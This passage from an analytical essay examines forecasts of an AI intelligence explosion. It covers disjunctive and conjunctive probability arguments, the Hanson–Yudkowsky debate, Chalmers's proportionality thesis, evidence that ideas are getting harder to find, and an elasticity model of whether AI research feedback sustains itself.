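Suppose there are $n$ routes to an outcome, each with probability $p$, and that the failure of one tells us nothing about the others. They all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If five independent routes each have a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 0.83. Someone who accepts these estimates should be about 83% confident in the outcome, even though they think each route will probably fail.

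Now suppose that every route also needs some further condition, which holds with probability $r$, and that $p$ is the chance of each route given that it does hold. The total becomes

$$r \times \left(1 - (1-p)^n\right).$$

If $r$ is 0.3, the same five routes give 0.25. The table keeps $p$ at 0.3 and varies the number of routes.

| Number of routes | Total with no shared requirement | Total with a shared requirement at 0.3 |
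|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.30 |

With the shared requirement, the total can never exceed 0.3. An advocate who goes from five routes to twenty raises it by about five percentage points. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines have tried water wheels, magnets and shifting weights, but every design required creating energy from nothing. For them $r$ was zero, so more designs could not raise the total. The prosecutor with three motives has a similar problem if the defendant was abroad on the night of the murder.

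This is a numerical version of Kruel's complaint about hidden conditions. It also explains why two people can agree on the probability of each route and still disagree on the total.

The formula is easy to misuse because "each route has a 30% chance" is ambiguous. In the calculation above, 0.3 is the chance that a route works *once the shared requirement holds*. If someone instead means 30% overall, with doubt about the requirement already included, multiplying by $r$ counts that doubt twice. With an overall chance of 30% per route and $r$ at 0.3, each route must be certain once the requirement holds, and the total for five routes is 30%. With $r$ at 0.6, each route has a 50% chance once the requirement holds, and the total is 58%. With no shared requirement, the total is 83% again. An advocate who lists five routes at 30% overall could therefore justify a total anywhere from 30% to 83%,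 depending on how much of the doubt about each route is about a shared requirement.

Routes can also be correlated without sharing a strict requirement. Take again the even odds that AI research yields readily to more and better AI labour. If it does, each of five routes has a 50% chance of working, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Every route then has a 30% chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one works is

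$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.5^5) + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.9^5) \approx 0.69.$$

The total is lower than 83% because the routes tend to fail together. If the first four fail, AI research is probably the stubborn kind, and the chance that the fifth works drops from 30% to about 13%. This kind of correlation raised the chance that every condition in a chain holds, but it lowers the chance that at least one route works. Someone who wrongly treats the routes as independent will therefore usually be too confident in the outcome.

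Advocates can pad a list of routes, just as skeptics can lengthen a chain of steps. For example, an advocate might split "AI improves its own software", a single route at 30%, into "AI improves its training methods" and "AI improves its architecture". If each half keeps the 30% and the advocate treats the two as independent, the total rises to 51% without any new evidence. An advocate can check for this by asking whether they would be very surprised to see one work and the other fail. If so, the two are probably one route.

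### Eyes, markets and explosions

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, used the disjunctive argument in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets, outcomes that can come about by several paths and can gather momentum once they begin. A forecaster may be able to predict such an outcome without knowing which path will lead to it.

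Biologists often estimate that eyes have evolved independently forty or more times. Someone looking at the early animals could have correctly predicted that eyes would evolve, even if they were wrong about which animals would develop them and what kind they would be.

But biologists know how often eyes evolved because they can study the animals. People have only imagined the paths to an explosion, and nobody has yet seen one lead there. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, saying that if he had seen the outcome on a hundred planets in roughly our situation, he would be talking about that instead. Even the many routes to eyes shared a requirement. Nearly all eyes use opsins, a family of light-sensitive proteins that animals inherited from distant ancestors, and we know this requirement was met because eyes exist.

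Someone might build human-level AI by training ever larger networks, by copying the structure of the brain or by some method not yet invented. Having several routes makes it more likely that one will succeed, but each leads to an explosion only if AI progress then speeds up by itself. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued for that step too, pointing for instance to the ease of copying a digital mind and giving it more hardware. Those advantages are reasons to expect a powerful AI, but every route to an explosion also requires the AI to keep finding improvements at an increasing rate.

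### Why people misjudge lists and chains

Muehlhauser and Salamon added that people tend to underestimate the probability of outcomes that can come about in many ways. Good experimental evidence supports this, but it helps advocates less than it first appears to.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose which of two gambles to bet on. Some gambles depended on a single event, and others on a series. A single-event gamble might be to draw a red marble from a bag with 50% red marbles. Another gamble was to draw red seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, putting the marble back each time. A third was to draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles.

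| Gamble | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red seven times running, from a bag with 90% red | 48% |
| Red once, from a bag with 50% red | 50% |
| Red at least once in seven draws, from a bag with 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the run of seven to the single draw, and most preferred the single draw to the gamble on at least one red. They chose the less likely event both times. They seem to start from the probability of red on one draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust too little for there being seven draws.

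The third gamble resembles the advocate's list, in which each route is unlikely but one success is enough. People who judge an explosion this way will probably underestimate its probability. The first gamble resembles the skeptic's chain, in which each condition looks likely but all must hold, and people who judge an explosion that way will overestimate its probability. We can't use the experiment to tell which way we are wrong about AI until we know which gamble AI resembles, and that is part of what the two sides are arguing about.

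Bar-Hillel's finding that people overrate long chains and Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy can both be true, though they may seem to conflict. The people in the experiment judged the whole series by feel, while Yudkowsky criticizes people who assign a probability to each stage and multiply them.

The chances of winning also differed by only two percentage points from one gamble to the next. A small error could lead someone to pick the wrong one, so the choices show the direction of the bias much better than its size. Anyone who has used the formula $1 - (1-p)^n$ has already corrected for the bias, so raising the result further because people underrate disjunctions would correct for it twice.

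### The skeptic's list

Skeptics can make their own list of obstacles, any one of which might stop the loop that an explosion needs to keep going. Similarly, a nuclear reactor can break down if any essential part fails, even if each part is reliable.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* raises several such obstacles. Intelligence may quickly run into diminishing returns. A mind may be unable to manage its own complexity, as many people can't manage the complexity of a worm's brain. Deliberate experiments may use too many resources for what they discover, compared with evolution's blind trial and error. And a machine with limited resources has to weigh improving itself against directly pursuing its goals.

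These are mostly questions, and the post often says that we don't know the answers. They are possibilities, like Yudkowsky's scenarios. But if five independent obstacles each have a 30% chance of stopping the loop, the chance that at least one will stop it is 83%. An advocate who gives each of five independent routes to explosive self-improvement a 30% chance can use the same formula to become 83% confident in the opposite conclusion.

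The advocate overlooks that an obstacle may block all the routes, while the skeptic overlooks that it may block only one. The skeptic's list of obstacles also restates the chain of conditions from the previous section, because each obstacle is a way for one of those conditions to fail. The list therefore adds no new evidence to a chain that already includes those conditions.

To put routes and obstacles into one calculation, first separate the obstacles that would stop every route from those that would stop only one. Let $b_1, b_2, \ldots, b_m$ be the chances of the common obstacles, each given that the earlier ones turn out not to apply. Let $q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_n$ be the chances of the individual routes when no common obstacle applies, with any obstacle peculiar to a route already counted in its $q$. If the routes are otherwise independent, the probability of the outcome is

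$$(1-b_1)(1-b_2)\cdots(1-b_m) \times \left[1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_n)\right].$$

The first part is the $r$ of the earlier formula, built up from the common obstacles.

In an example with invented numbers, two people, Ines and Tom, agree about three routes but disagree about the common obstacles. If no common obstacle applies, both give 40% to an AI rewriting its own software, 20% to a sudden large gain in hardware, and 40% to a workforce of copies doing research together.

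| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to better AI researchers diminish too quickly | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Slow experiments or scarce computing power hold back every route | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Neither obstacle applies | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| At least one route works, if neither applies | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Probability of an explosion | 40% | 11% |
| The same, after adding a fourth route at 0.30 | 45% | 12% |

An advocate could raise Tom's estimate from 11% to 23% by persuading him that the probability of returns diminishing too quickly is 35% rather than 70%. Describing a fourth way in which AI might improve explosively would barely change it. A skeptic trying to lower Ines's estimate would likewise do better to look for an obstacle common to all the routes, since proving that sudden gains in hardware are impossible would only lower it from 40% to 36%.

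Skeptics need to be as careful about correlation as advocates. An AI that can't manage its own complexity would find each improvement harder than the last, so this obstacle may just be one reason why returns would diminish. Skeptics who count unmanageable complexity and diminishing returns as independent obstacles will overestimate the chance that at least one of them prevents explosive self-improvement.

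An obstacle must also last long enough to rule out the prediction it is used against. If scarce computing power holds AI back for ten years, that would refute a prediction of an explosion within five years but barely weaken a prediction of one this century, since companies can build more computers in the meantime. Obstacles that seem decisive against a takeoff in weeks are often much weaker evidence against the more general claim that AI will improve itself explosively.

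### Under a week or over a century

Yudkowsky's post describes another method, the "antiprediction". This is a claim that sounds startlingly specific, though the person making it is only refusing to bet on one small region among all the possibilities. His basic example is "You won't win the lottery", as a reply to the man who rated his chance at fifty-fifty. Yudkowsky thinks "aliens will have no sense of humour" is similar. It sounds bold to us because everyone we know has a sense of humour.

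Not all his readers accepted that example. Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the debate, answered that useful traits tend to recur, so some human traits may be common among minds in general. Another reader asked how much we learn about real possibilities by imagining a space with a humour axis when we don't know which minds anyone could build. These objections don't apply to the lottery, where counting combinations gives the right answer because we know the machine makes each one equally likely.

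Yudkowsky's claim that an explosion would probably take under a week or over a century is an antiprediction too. A week, he notes, is $10^{49}$ Planck intervals (the Planck time is a unit from physics, about $5 \times 10^{-44}$ seconds). On a logarithmic scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe, where each tenfold increase takes up the same space, the timescales of human life have no special place. He admitted that the argument was naive, but it is worth testing because its conclusion sounds so modest.

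His arithmetic is correct. A week and a century are less than four factors of ten apart on a scale that covers about 61, so the stretch between them is about 6% of the range. But other choices of range give quite different answers.

| Range over which the duration is equally likely to fall anywhere | Under a week | A week to a century | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck time to the age of the universe, logarithmic | 81% | 6% | 13% |
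| One tick of a two-gigahertz processor to the age of the universe, logarithmic | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| One hour to a thousand years, logarithmic | 32% | 54% | 14% |
| Zero to a thousand years, ordinary scale | 0.002% | 10% | 90% |

More than half of the first range consists of durations shorter than one tick of the processors that Yudkowsky assumes, which is too short for any AI running on them to improve itself. Yet these impossible durations supply most of the 81%. A scale from an hour to a thousand years seems at least as reasonable, and it gives more than half the probability to the stretch that was supposed to be a tiny target. On an ordinary scale, with every year equally likely, a takeoff of under a week gets almost no probability. So the conclusion comes from the choice of range and scale, and choosing well requires knowing something about how AI improves itself.

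Some reasons favour the middle of the range of durations. Computer chips take weeks or months to make, and power stations take years to build. A takeoff that depended on such things would be fairly likely to last between a week and a century. A takeoff made up entirely of software changes might be much faster. These reasons are based on the steps in the loop and have nothing to do with the number of Planck intervals in a week.

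Hanson was unimpressed when Yudkowsky brought up the Planck intervals. He compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. Yudkowsky himself said that his core argument could still hold if the foom took two years, which is well within the range he had treated as an unlikely target.

Yudkowsky needs another step to get from "under a week or over a century" to "under a week". He says that an AI that would take over a century will be "trumped" by a faster one. This treats the AIs as independent draws, so that with enough of them one is likely to be fast. Like the other disjunctive arguments, it is weaker if the AIs are slow for a shared reason. A better AI may well overtake those that are slow because of their own poor design, but if all of them are slow because experiments take a long time or ideas are hard to find,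 the fastest will be slow too.

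## Choosing historical precedents

To judge whether every self-improving AI would be slow for the same reason, people usually point to something that has already happened. Forecasters call a set of past cases used this way a reference class. Someone who compares AI to the industrial revolution will expect something different from someone who compares it to the origin of life or the computer-chip industry. Their forecasts may differ by a factor of ten even if they agree on the facts about AI.

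### Hanson's tools and growth jumps

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to develop tools that help improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and continue until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, and occasionally a group of them improves together unusually fast, but these "storms" usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

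The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. If he is right, advocates need to explain why a small group of AIs could do without such a community.

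Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He thought the cases differed in how directly a process's output feeds back into the process. A computer mouse saves an engineer some time but doesn't improve her thinking. An AI that improves its own reasoning uses the improved reasoning in the next round of work.

Hanson also argued from a much longer history, in which growth has mostly been steady, with rare jumps to a faster rate. These jumps came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern continued, the next jump would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every one to four weeks or so. But he put the probability of one hand-coded AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

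Hanson's reason was that many people shared in the gains from farming and industry, mainly because information leaked and neighbours could copy. But he granted that some older innovations had gone differently. Our form of life, for example, seems to have eliminated all trace of any other on Earth. Anyone who uses Hanson's examples therefore has to decide whether AI is more like industry or early life, which depends partly on how easily one laboratory can learn what another has done. The series is also very short, and Hanson chose the cases in it because growth had sped up. He gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

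### Yudkowsky's new thing under the Sun

Yudkowsky thought that forecasts of self-improving AI should take what he called the "weak inside view", which means picturing the causes at work and drawing rough conclusions where the support strongly favors one side. Exact calculation works when people understand each part precisely, as engineers did when they calculated the path of the first moon rocket before launch. For an ordinary project, such as a new kitchen, people do better to ask how long similar projects took, since their plans tend to be too optimistic. But when the underlying causes change, he argued, past cases stop being a guide and people only quarrel about which ones are similar, so the weak inside view is the best anyone can do.

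Yudkowsky considered the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The record comes entirely from a time when human brains, all running at about the same speed, did the engineering. Yudkowsky expected progress to speed up if better-designed minds running a million times faster took over, though he wouldn't say by how much.

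His main precedent was the first replicator, the molecule or cycle of chemicals from which all life descends. For nine billion years before it, he wrote, how long one star burned had no effect on what the next was like. Then the replicator began to copy itself, and some copies contained errors that made them better at copying. This was the first process to find improvements and build on them, and nobody could have predicted its products, such as squirrels, by extending earlier trends.

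The first self-replicating molecule is a good precedent for how much a new kind of process can change, and for how something with a single origin can leave everything else behind, but a poor one for speed, because evolution took billions of years to get from that molecule to an animal. The step from chimpanzee to human was much faster, and Yudkowsky described it as a small change in design that brought a huge gain in power. Skeptics answer that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so a small change could still produce a large gain in that ability. They argue that AI companies, by contrast, look for useful abilities all the time and will probably make the gains in smaller steps.

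Neither case involves a mind redesigning itself, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on this. Evolution made the human brain, and people with that brain made science, but science hasn't yet given anyone a much better brain. He illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed. If its speed instead grew in proportion to the distance already travelled, that distance would grow exponentially rather than linearly.

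Hanson replied that everything is new to us at some point, and that people always make sense of it with "abstractions" they formed from older things. An abstraction keeps some features and ignores others. For instance, to judge whether a hammer is dangerous in a thunderstorm, we only need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. He trusted the abstractions of growth economics because thousands of researchers had tried them on many different systems over decades, while Yudkowsky had developed his own, which few others used.

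Yudkowsky answered that somebody has to choose the abstraction, and that grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together very nearly assumes the conclusion. He also pointed out that there are two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. One can note that it killed other people, or one can know what its poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

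Both men seem partly right. Reasoning from a known mechanism is better than counting cases. But we know hemlock's chemistry from many experiments, and nobody had done comparable experiments on minds that redesign themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to think of a historical case in which his kind of reasoning had competed with simple extrapolation, so his method had no track record. If self-improving AI is as new as he said, we can't use the first replicator to estimate its probability either. He accepted this, and used the comparison only to suggest how large the event would be.

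### Chalmers's premise

In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers states what must be true for AI self-improvement to accelerate. His "proportionality thesis" holds that, among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields a proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its maker can always design another 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer.

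The thesis may be only approximately true. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is a fixed fraction of the one before, the total gain depends heavily on that fraction.

| Each gain as a share of the previous one | Highest intelligence ever reached, relative to the original designer |
|---|---|
| 100% | No limit |
| 99% | About 17,000 times |
| 95% | About 7 times |
| 90% | About 2.7 times |
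| 50% | About 1.2 times |

So a skeptic has to show how quickly returns diminish, because at 99% they diminish in every generation and the machines still pass a hundredfold gain in the 65th. An advocate has to take even a small decline seriously, since at 95% the process ends at seven times the starting point.

There is little evidence for the thesis. Chalmers observed that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, determined whether someone designed a computer or nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns stay high through many generations. Chalmers also switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't invent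 the computer.

In a comment on lukeprog's post *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), antigonus pointed out a related gap. A smarter designer will build any given machine more quickly. But an explosion requires each designer to build a machine smarter than itself in less time than its own construction took, and that machine has to be smarter each time. An AI with an IQ of 180 may be far better than people at building one with an IQ of 190, yet still take longer to do it than people took to build the AI with an IQ of 180.

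Chalmers agrees that his argument may depend largely on this thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 replies to his original article concentrated on it. But he suggests that speed and numbers might be enough even if machines soon reach the limits of clever design. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. This seems to be his best argument, because it doesn't require a long series of better designs. But most of the project's money went into plants for making uranium and plutonium, which a second of brilliant thought could not have built.

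He also reports a parody of Good's argument that a teacher put to him at Berkeley. Suppose we train a superteacher who surpasses all existing teachers. Training teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this, perhaps because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because pupils' brains have limits. An advocate can reply that a designer of AI can change the brain as well as the lessons. That is a real difference, but advocates have to support it with facts about AI, because Good's argument has the same form in both cases.

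### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad would rather look at the long record of research than at one genius. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.

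The standard work on this is by four economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write growth as a product:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}.$$

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* finds that the number of researchers is rising substantially and their productivity is falling sharply in a wide range of industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's law, where doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this and other evidence and reaches much the same view.

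Advocates can accept all of this, because the doublings continued. As Bloom and colleagues explain, large increases in research effort offset the fall in productivity. Thorstad measures the 18-fold decline from 1971 to 2014, long enough for about 21 doublings at one every two years. Each doubling took roughly 14% more researchers than the last, but density rose about three-million-fold over the period. The chip industry had to hire the extra researchers from outside, but better AI might do the extra research itself. If the three-million-fold improvement in chips had also supplied even 18 times as much research effort, the doublings could have continued at the same pace with no new staff.

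We can't judge that reply without measuring how much research effort a given improvement in AI supplies and how quickly AI ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* accepts that returns to research have fallen but disputes that the cause lies in the ideas. If the cause were the way people organize research, for example, AI researchers might not have the same problem. Thorstad grants that AI would escape one cause of the decline, the difficulty people have in mastering an ever larger body of knowledge. He thinks the rest of the decline happens because ideas themselves get harder to find, which would slow any researcher, human or AI.

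### Bottlenecks, physics and the choice of scale

Thorstad gives several other reasons to expect a slowdown, including one from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast but the remaining tenth can't speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. AI research includes making chips, building power stations and waiting for experiments to finish, and it would be strange if all of these suddenly became thousands of times faster.

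This is a good argument against a takeoff in days, but research at ten times the present pace would still make a decade's progress in one year. The arithmetic also holds only if the slow tenth is permanent, and researchers can look for ways around it, such as running smaller experiments. How well they could do this is one of the main points in dispute.

Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if they carry too much energy, and a new chip factory costs billions. These facts explain why Moore's law is coming to an end, but they are weaker evidence about the limits of intelligence. A human brain runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, so physics allows human intelligence with very little power, and nobody has shown that the limit is just above the human level.

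His last argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly at best. The number of transistors on the best chips also rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

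But a straight line on one scale may be an exponential on another. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad's challenge still applies in a different form. An advocate who chooses a scale on which AI grows explosively has to explain why a gain on that scale brings a proportional gain in the ability to design AI. Until someone explains this, linear and exponential curves are both weak evidence.

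### Chollet on the pace of science

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, took the whole of science as his precedent. His 2017 essay on the impossibility of an intelligence explosion concludes that civilization has long been improving itself recursively at a roughly linear pace, and that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions prevent anything faster. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes these conclusions at length.

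Science resembles self-improving AI in that past results and instruments help produce new ones. Its resources have also grown exponentially. Chollet argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that science has nevertheless advanced linearly, and that a self-improving AI would likewise stagnate before long. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that people can accelerate any problem-solving process, but says that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part makes another part the bottleneck.

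Chollet's critics dispute his claim that progress is linear. Crivello thinks civilization's growth has already become exponential, and Windows on Theory's *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) says that progress has become much faster as more of the economy depends on moving information instead of goods. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale used to measure it. Bloom and colleagues describe research that sustained exponential growth, while Chollet describes research that advances linearly, though both start from a fast-growing number of researchers. Under Moore's law, for example, the number of transistors grows exponentially while the number of doublings per decade stays the same.

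In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) published Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which describes intelligence as the human superpower. On this view, the history of science shows what happens when knowledge and tools improve but the brains using them stay much the same. Yudkowsky had the same complaint about Engelbart. Chollet's precedent still seems stronger than Engelbart's, because it covers thousands of fields over several centuries and because AI research is itself a science with many parts. It suggests that after AI speeds up one part, people should look for the part that then limits overall progress.

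### How the 2008 debate looks now

Neither man foresaw how AI would advance. Hanson expected emulations of human brains to come first, in about two to six decades, and thought Yudkowsky was more inclined to expect a mind that programmers write by hand. Instead, companies trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of data. In 2021 Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had gone further, and sooner, than he had described when arguing with Hanson. He took this as a warning that reality can be more extreme than the claims he feels able to defend. He also said that his views had matched events better than Hanson's.

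Yudkowsky has a case on the importance and speed of AI progress, since in 2008 Hanson accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that success by direct programming was many decades away. But Yudkowsky's admission also counts against his own theory. AI went that far while people did the redesigning, with more computing power, more data and larger teams, so recursion contributed less than a reader of his 2008 posts would have expected. The two also differed by a factor of ten, 1% against 10%, on whether one system would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. That hasn't happened, which is compatible with both estimates.

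Yudkowsky had a sharper version of the dispute in 2021 with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who also takes fast growth seriously but expects it to build up smoothly. Yudkowsky summarized his own view as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. But both men expect fairly smooth progress for now. In a discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn, Yudkowsky separated a "slide", in which ordinary scaling makes AI more capable, from an "edge" beyond which it climbs to superintelligence by itself. We would learn little from years of smooth progress about whether there is an edge ahead.

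Christiano therefore pressed Yudkowsky for bets on almost anything. They found one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard by the end of 2025 at 16% or more, while Christiano first put it under 4% and later at about 8%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced systems with gold-medal scores.

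Yudkowsky gave the gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 4% to 8%, so by Bayes' rule the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two to four. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now lean towards Yudkowsky on how abruptly AI abilities can arrive. But this was a single question, and Christiano had said that a gold medal might come well before any massive effect on the economy. And because people built both systems, the result supports sudden progress in general much more than it supports progress that an AI produces by improving itself.

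### Weighing several precedents at once

A forecaster can use several precedents rather than one, including at least one that people who disagree with her would choose. For each, she estimates how likely explosive self-improvement would be if that precedent were the right guide. She then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to precedents that share more of their mechanism with AI.

Comparing mechanisms means asking what caused the outcome in each case and whether AI shares that cause. Engelbart's tools helped people make more tools but didn't change the toolmakers themselves. In fields like chip design, ideas get harder to find, as they presumably do in AI research, but those fields had to recruit their researchers from outside. In farming and industry, growth helped to produce more people and more ideas, which is closer to a loop that supplies its own researchers, though people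 still took twenty years to grow up. The first replicator and the human brain introduced new ways of searching for improvements, as a self-redesigning AI would, but they weren't designing their own successors. The list should also include failures where they were recorded. Engelbart's is a recorded failure among toolmakers, but nobody knows whether some early replicators copied themselves for a while and then died out.

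All the numbers below are illustrative. The question is whether AI will improve itself explosively once it can do AI research as well as people.

| Precedent | Chance of an explosion if this is the right guide | Skeptic's weight | Advocate's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that improve tools | 2% | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Research fields where ideas get harder to find | 5% | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Jumps in economic growth | 40% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
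| New ways of searching for improvements | 70% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Weighted total | | 12% | 46% |

The skeptic and the advocate agree on every number in the second column, but the advocate's total is almost four times the skeptic's. Halving the 5% for research fields would lower the skeptic's total by only one percentage point, so they would gain little by arguing about it. If the advocate persuaded the skeptic to move a weight of 0.1 from research fields to new ways of searching, the skeptic's total would rise by six or seven points.

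About three-quarters of the skeptic's 12% comes from precedents he gives a combined weight of only 0.2. To get down to 1%, he would have to cut that weight to 0.025 or less, even if he thought an explosion impossible under the other two precedents. He would then have to be at least 97.5% sure that AI research will progress as chips and computer mice did. To reach 60%, the advocate would have to give at least two-thirds of the total weight to new ways of searching, even if she gave none to tools or research fields. That precedent has very few cases, and none of them involved a mind redesigning itself.

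## Calculating whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Historical precedents only suggest how AI research might behave, and people can disagree about which precedent fits. Economists have recently tried to measure the feedback in AI research itself. They ask whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to offset the next improvement being harder to find. If it does, progress accelerates by itself; otherwise, it slows down unless people keep adding researchers or computing power.

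METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, wants to know whether the feedback loop sustains itself because the answer would help forecast whether AI's rapid progress will speed up (METR, 2026). Its researcher Tom Cunningham leads the group that made the most complete calculation so far.

### From better algorithms to better AI and back

Cunningham and colleagues begin with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train an AI to a given standard. By one simple measure, training an AI to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 700 times less computing power by 2026.

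$A$ is this efficiency, and $C$ is the capability of AI systems. With staff and computing power fixed, $A$ can affect the pace of further discoveries in two ways. First, past discoveries may help researchers make new ones, or they may have used up the easy ones. Second, better algorithms raise $C$, and more capable AI helps with the research.

An elasticity says by what percentage an output changes when one input rises by 1%. Let $a$ be the direct elasticity of the pace of discovery to $A$, let $b$ be its elasticity to $C$, and let $c$ be the elasticity of $C$ to $A$. If $A$ rises by 1%, capability rises by $c$ per cent, and this speeds up discovery by $b \times c$ per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

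$$a + bc > 1.$$

The threshold is one because growth is measured as a percentage. Once $A$ has doubled, another 1% improvement is twice as large as before, so discovery has to be twice as fast to keep the growth rate steady.

An elasticity slightly above one has surprisingly mild effects. In the table below, the first doubling of $A$ takes a year and the elasticity stays constant.

| Total elasticity | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
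|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |
| 2.0 | Half as long | 2 years |

At an elasticity of 1.2, progress accelerates by itself, but too slowly for a takeoff in weeks. An explosion therefore requires an elasticity well above one, or a first doubling that takes much less than a year.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related threshold by a different method. He divides the gain that AI returns to research by the rate at which research gets harder. If the ratio is above one, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. Having two independent derivations makes the condition more likely to be right, but doesn't show whether AI research meets it.

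### Three things to measure

To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{response of effort to capability} \times \text{response of capability to algorithms} > 1.$$

The product of the three factors is the strength of the loop.

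The return to research measures how much algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. When progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so it already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that effort also triples, which makes the return to research 1.

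To estimate how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. A model trained with twice the computing power scores about 4.5 points higher. If doubling algorithmic efficiency is worth as much as doubling computing power, this gives a factor of 6.5. A different capability scale would change this factor, but it would also change the second factor in the opposite direction, so their product would stay the same.

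They have almost no evidence for the response of effort to capability, so they calculate how large it must be for the feedback loop to sustain itself. With the other factors at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

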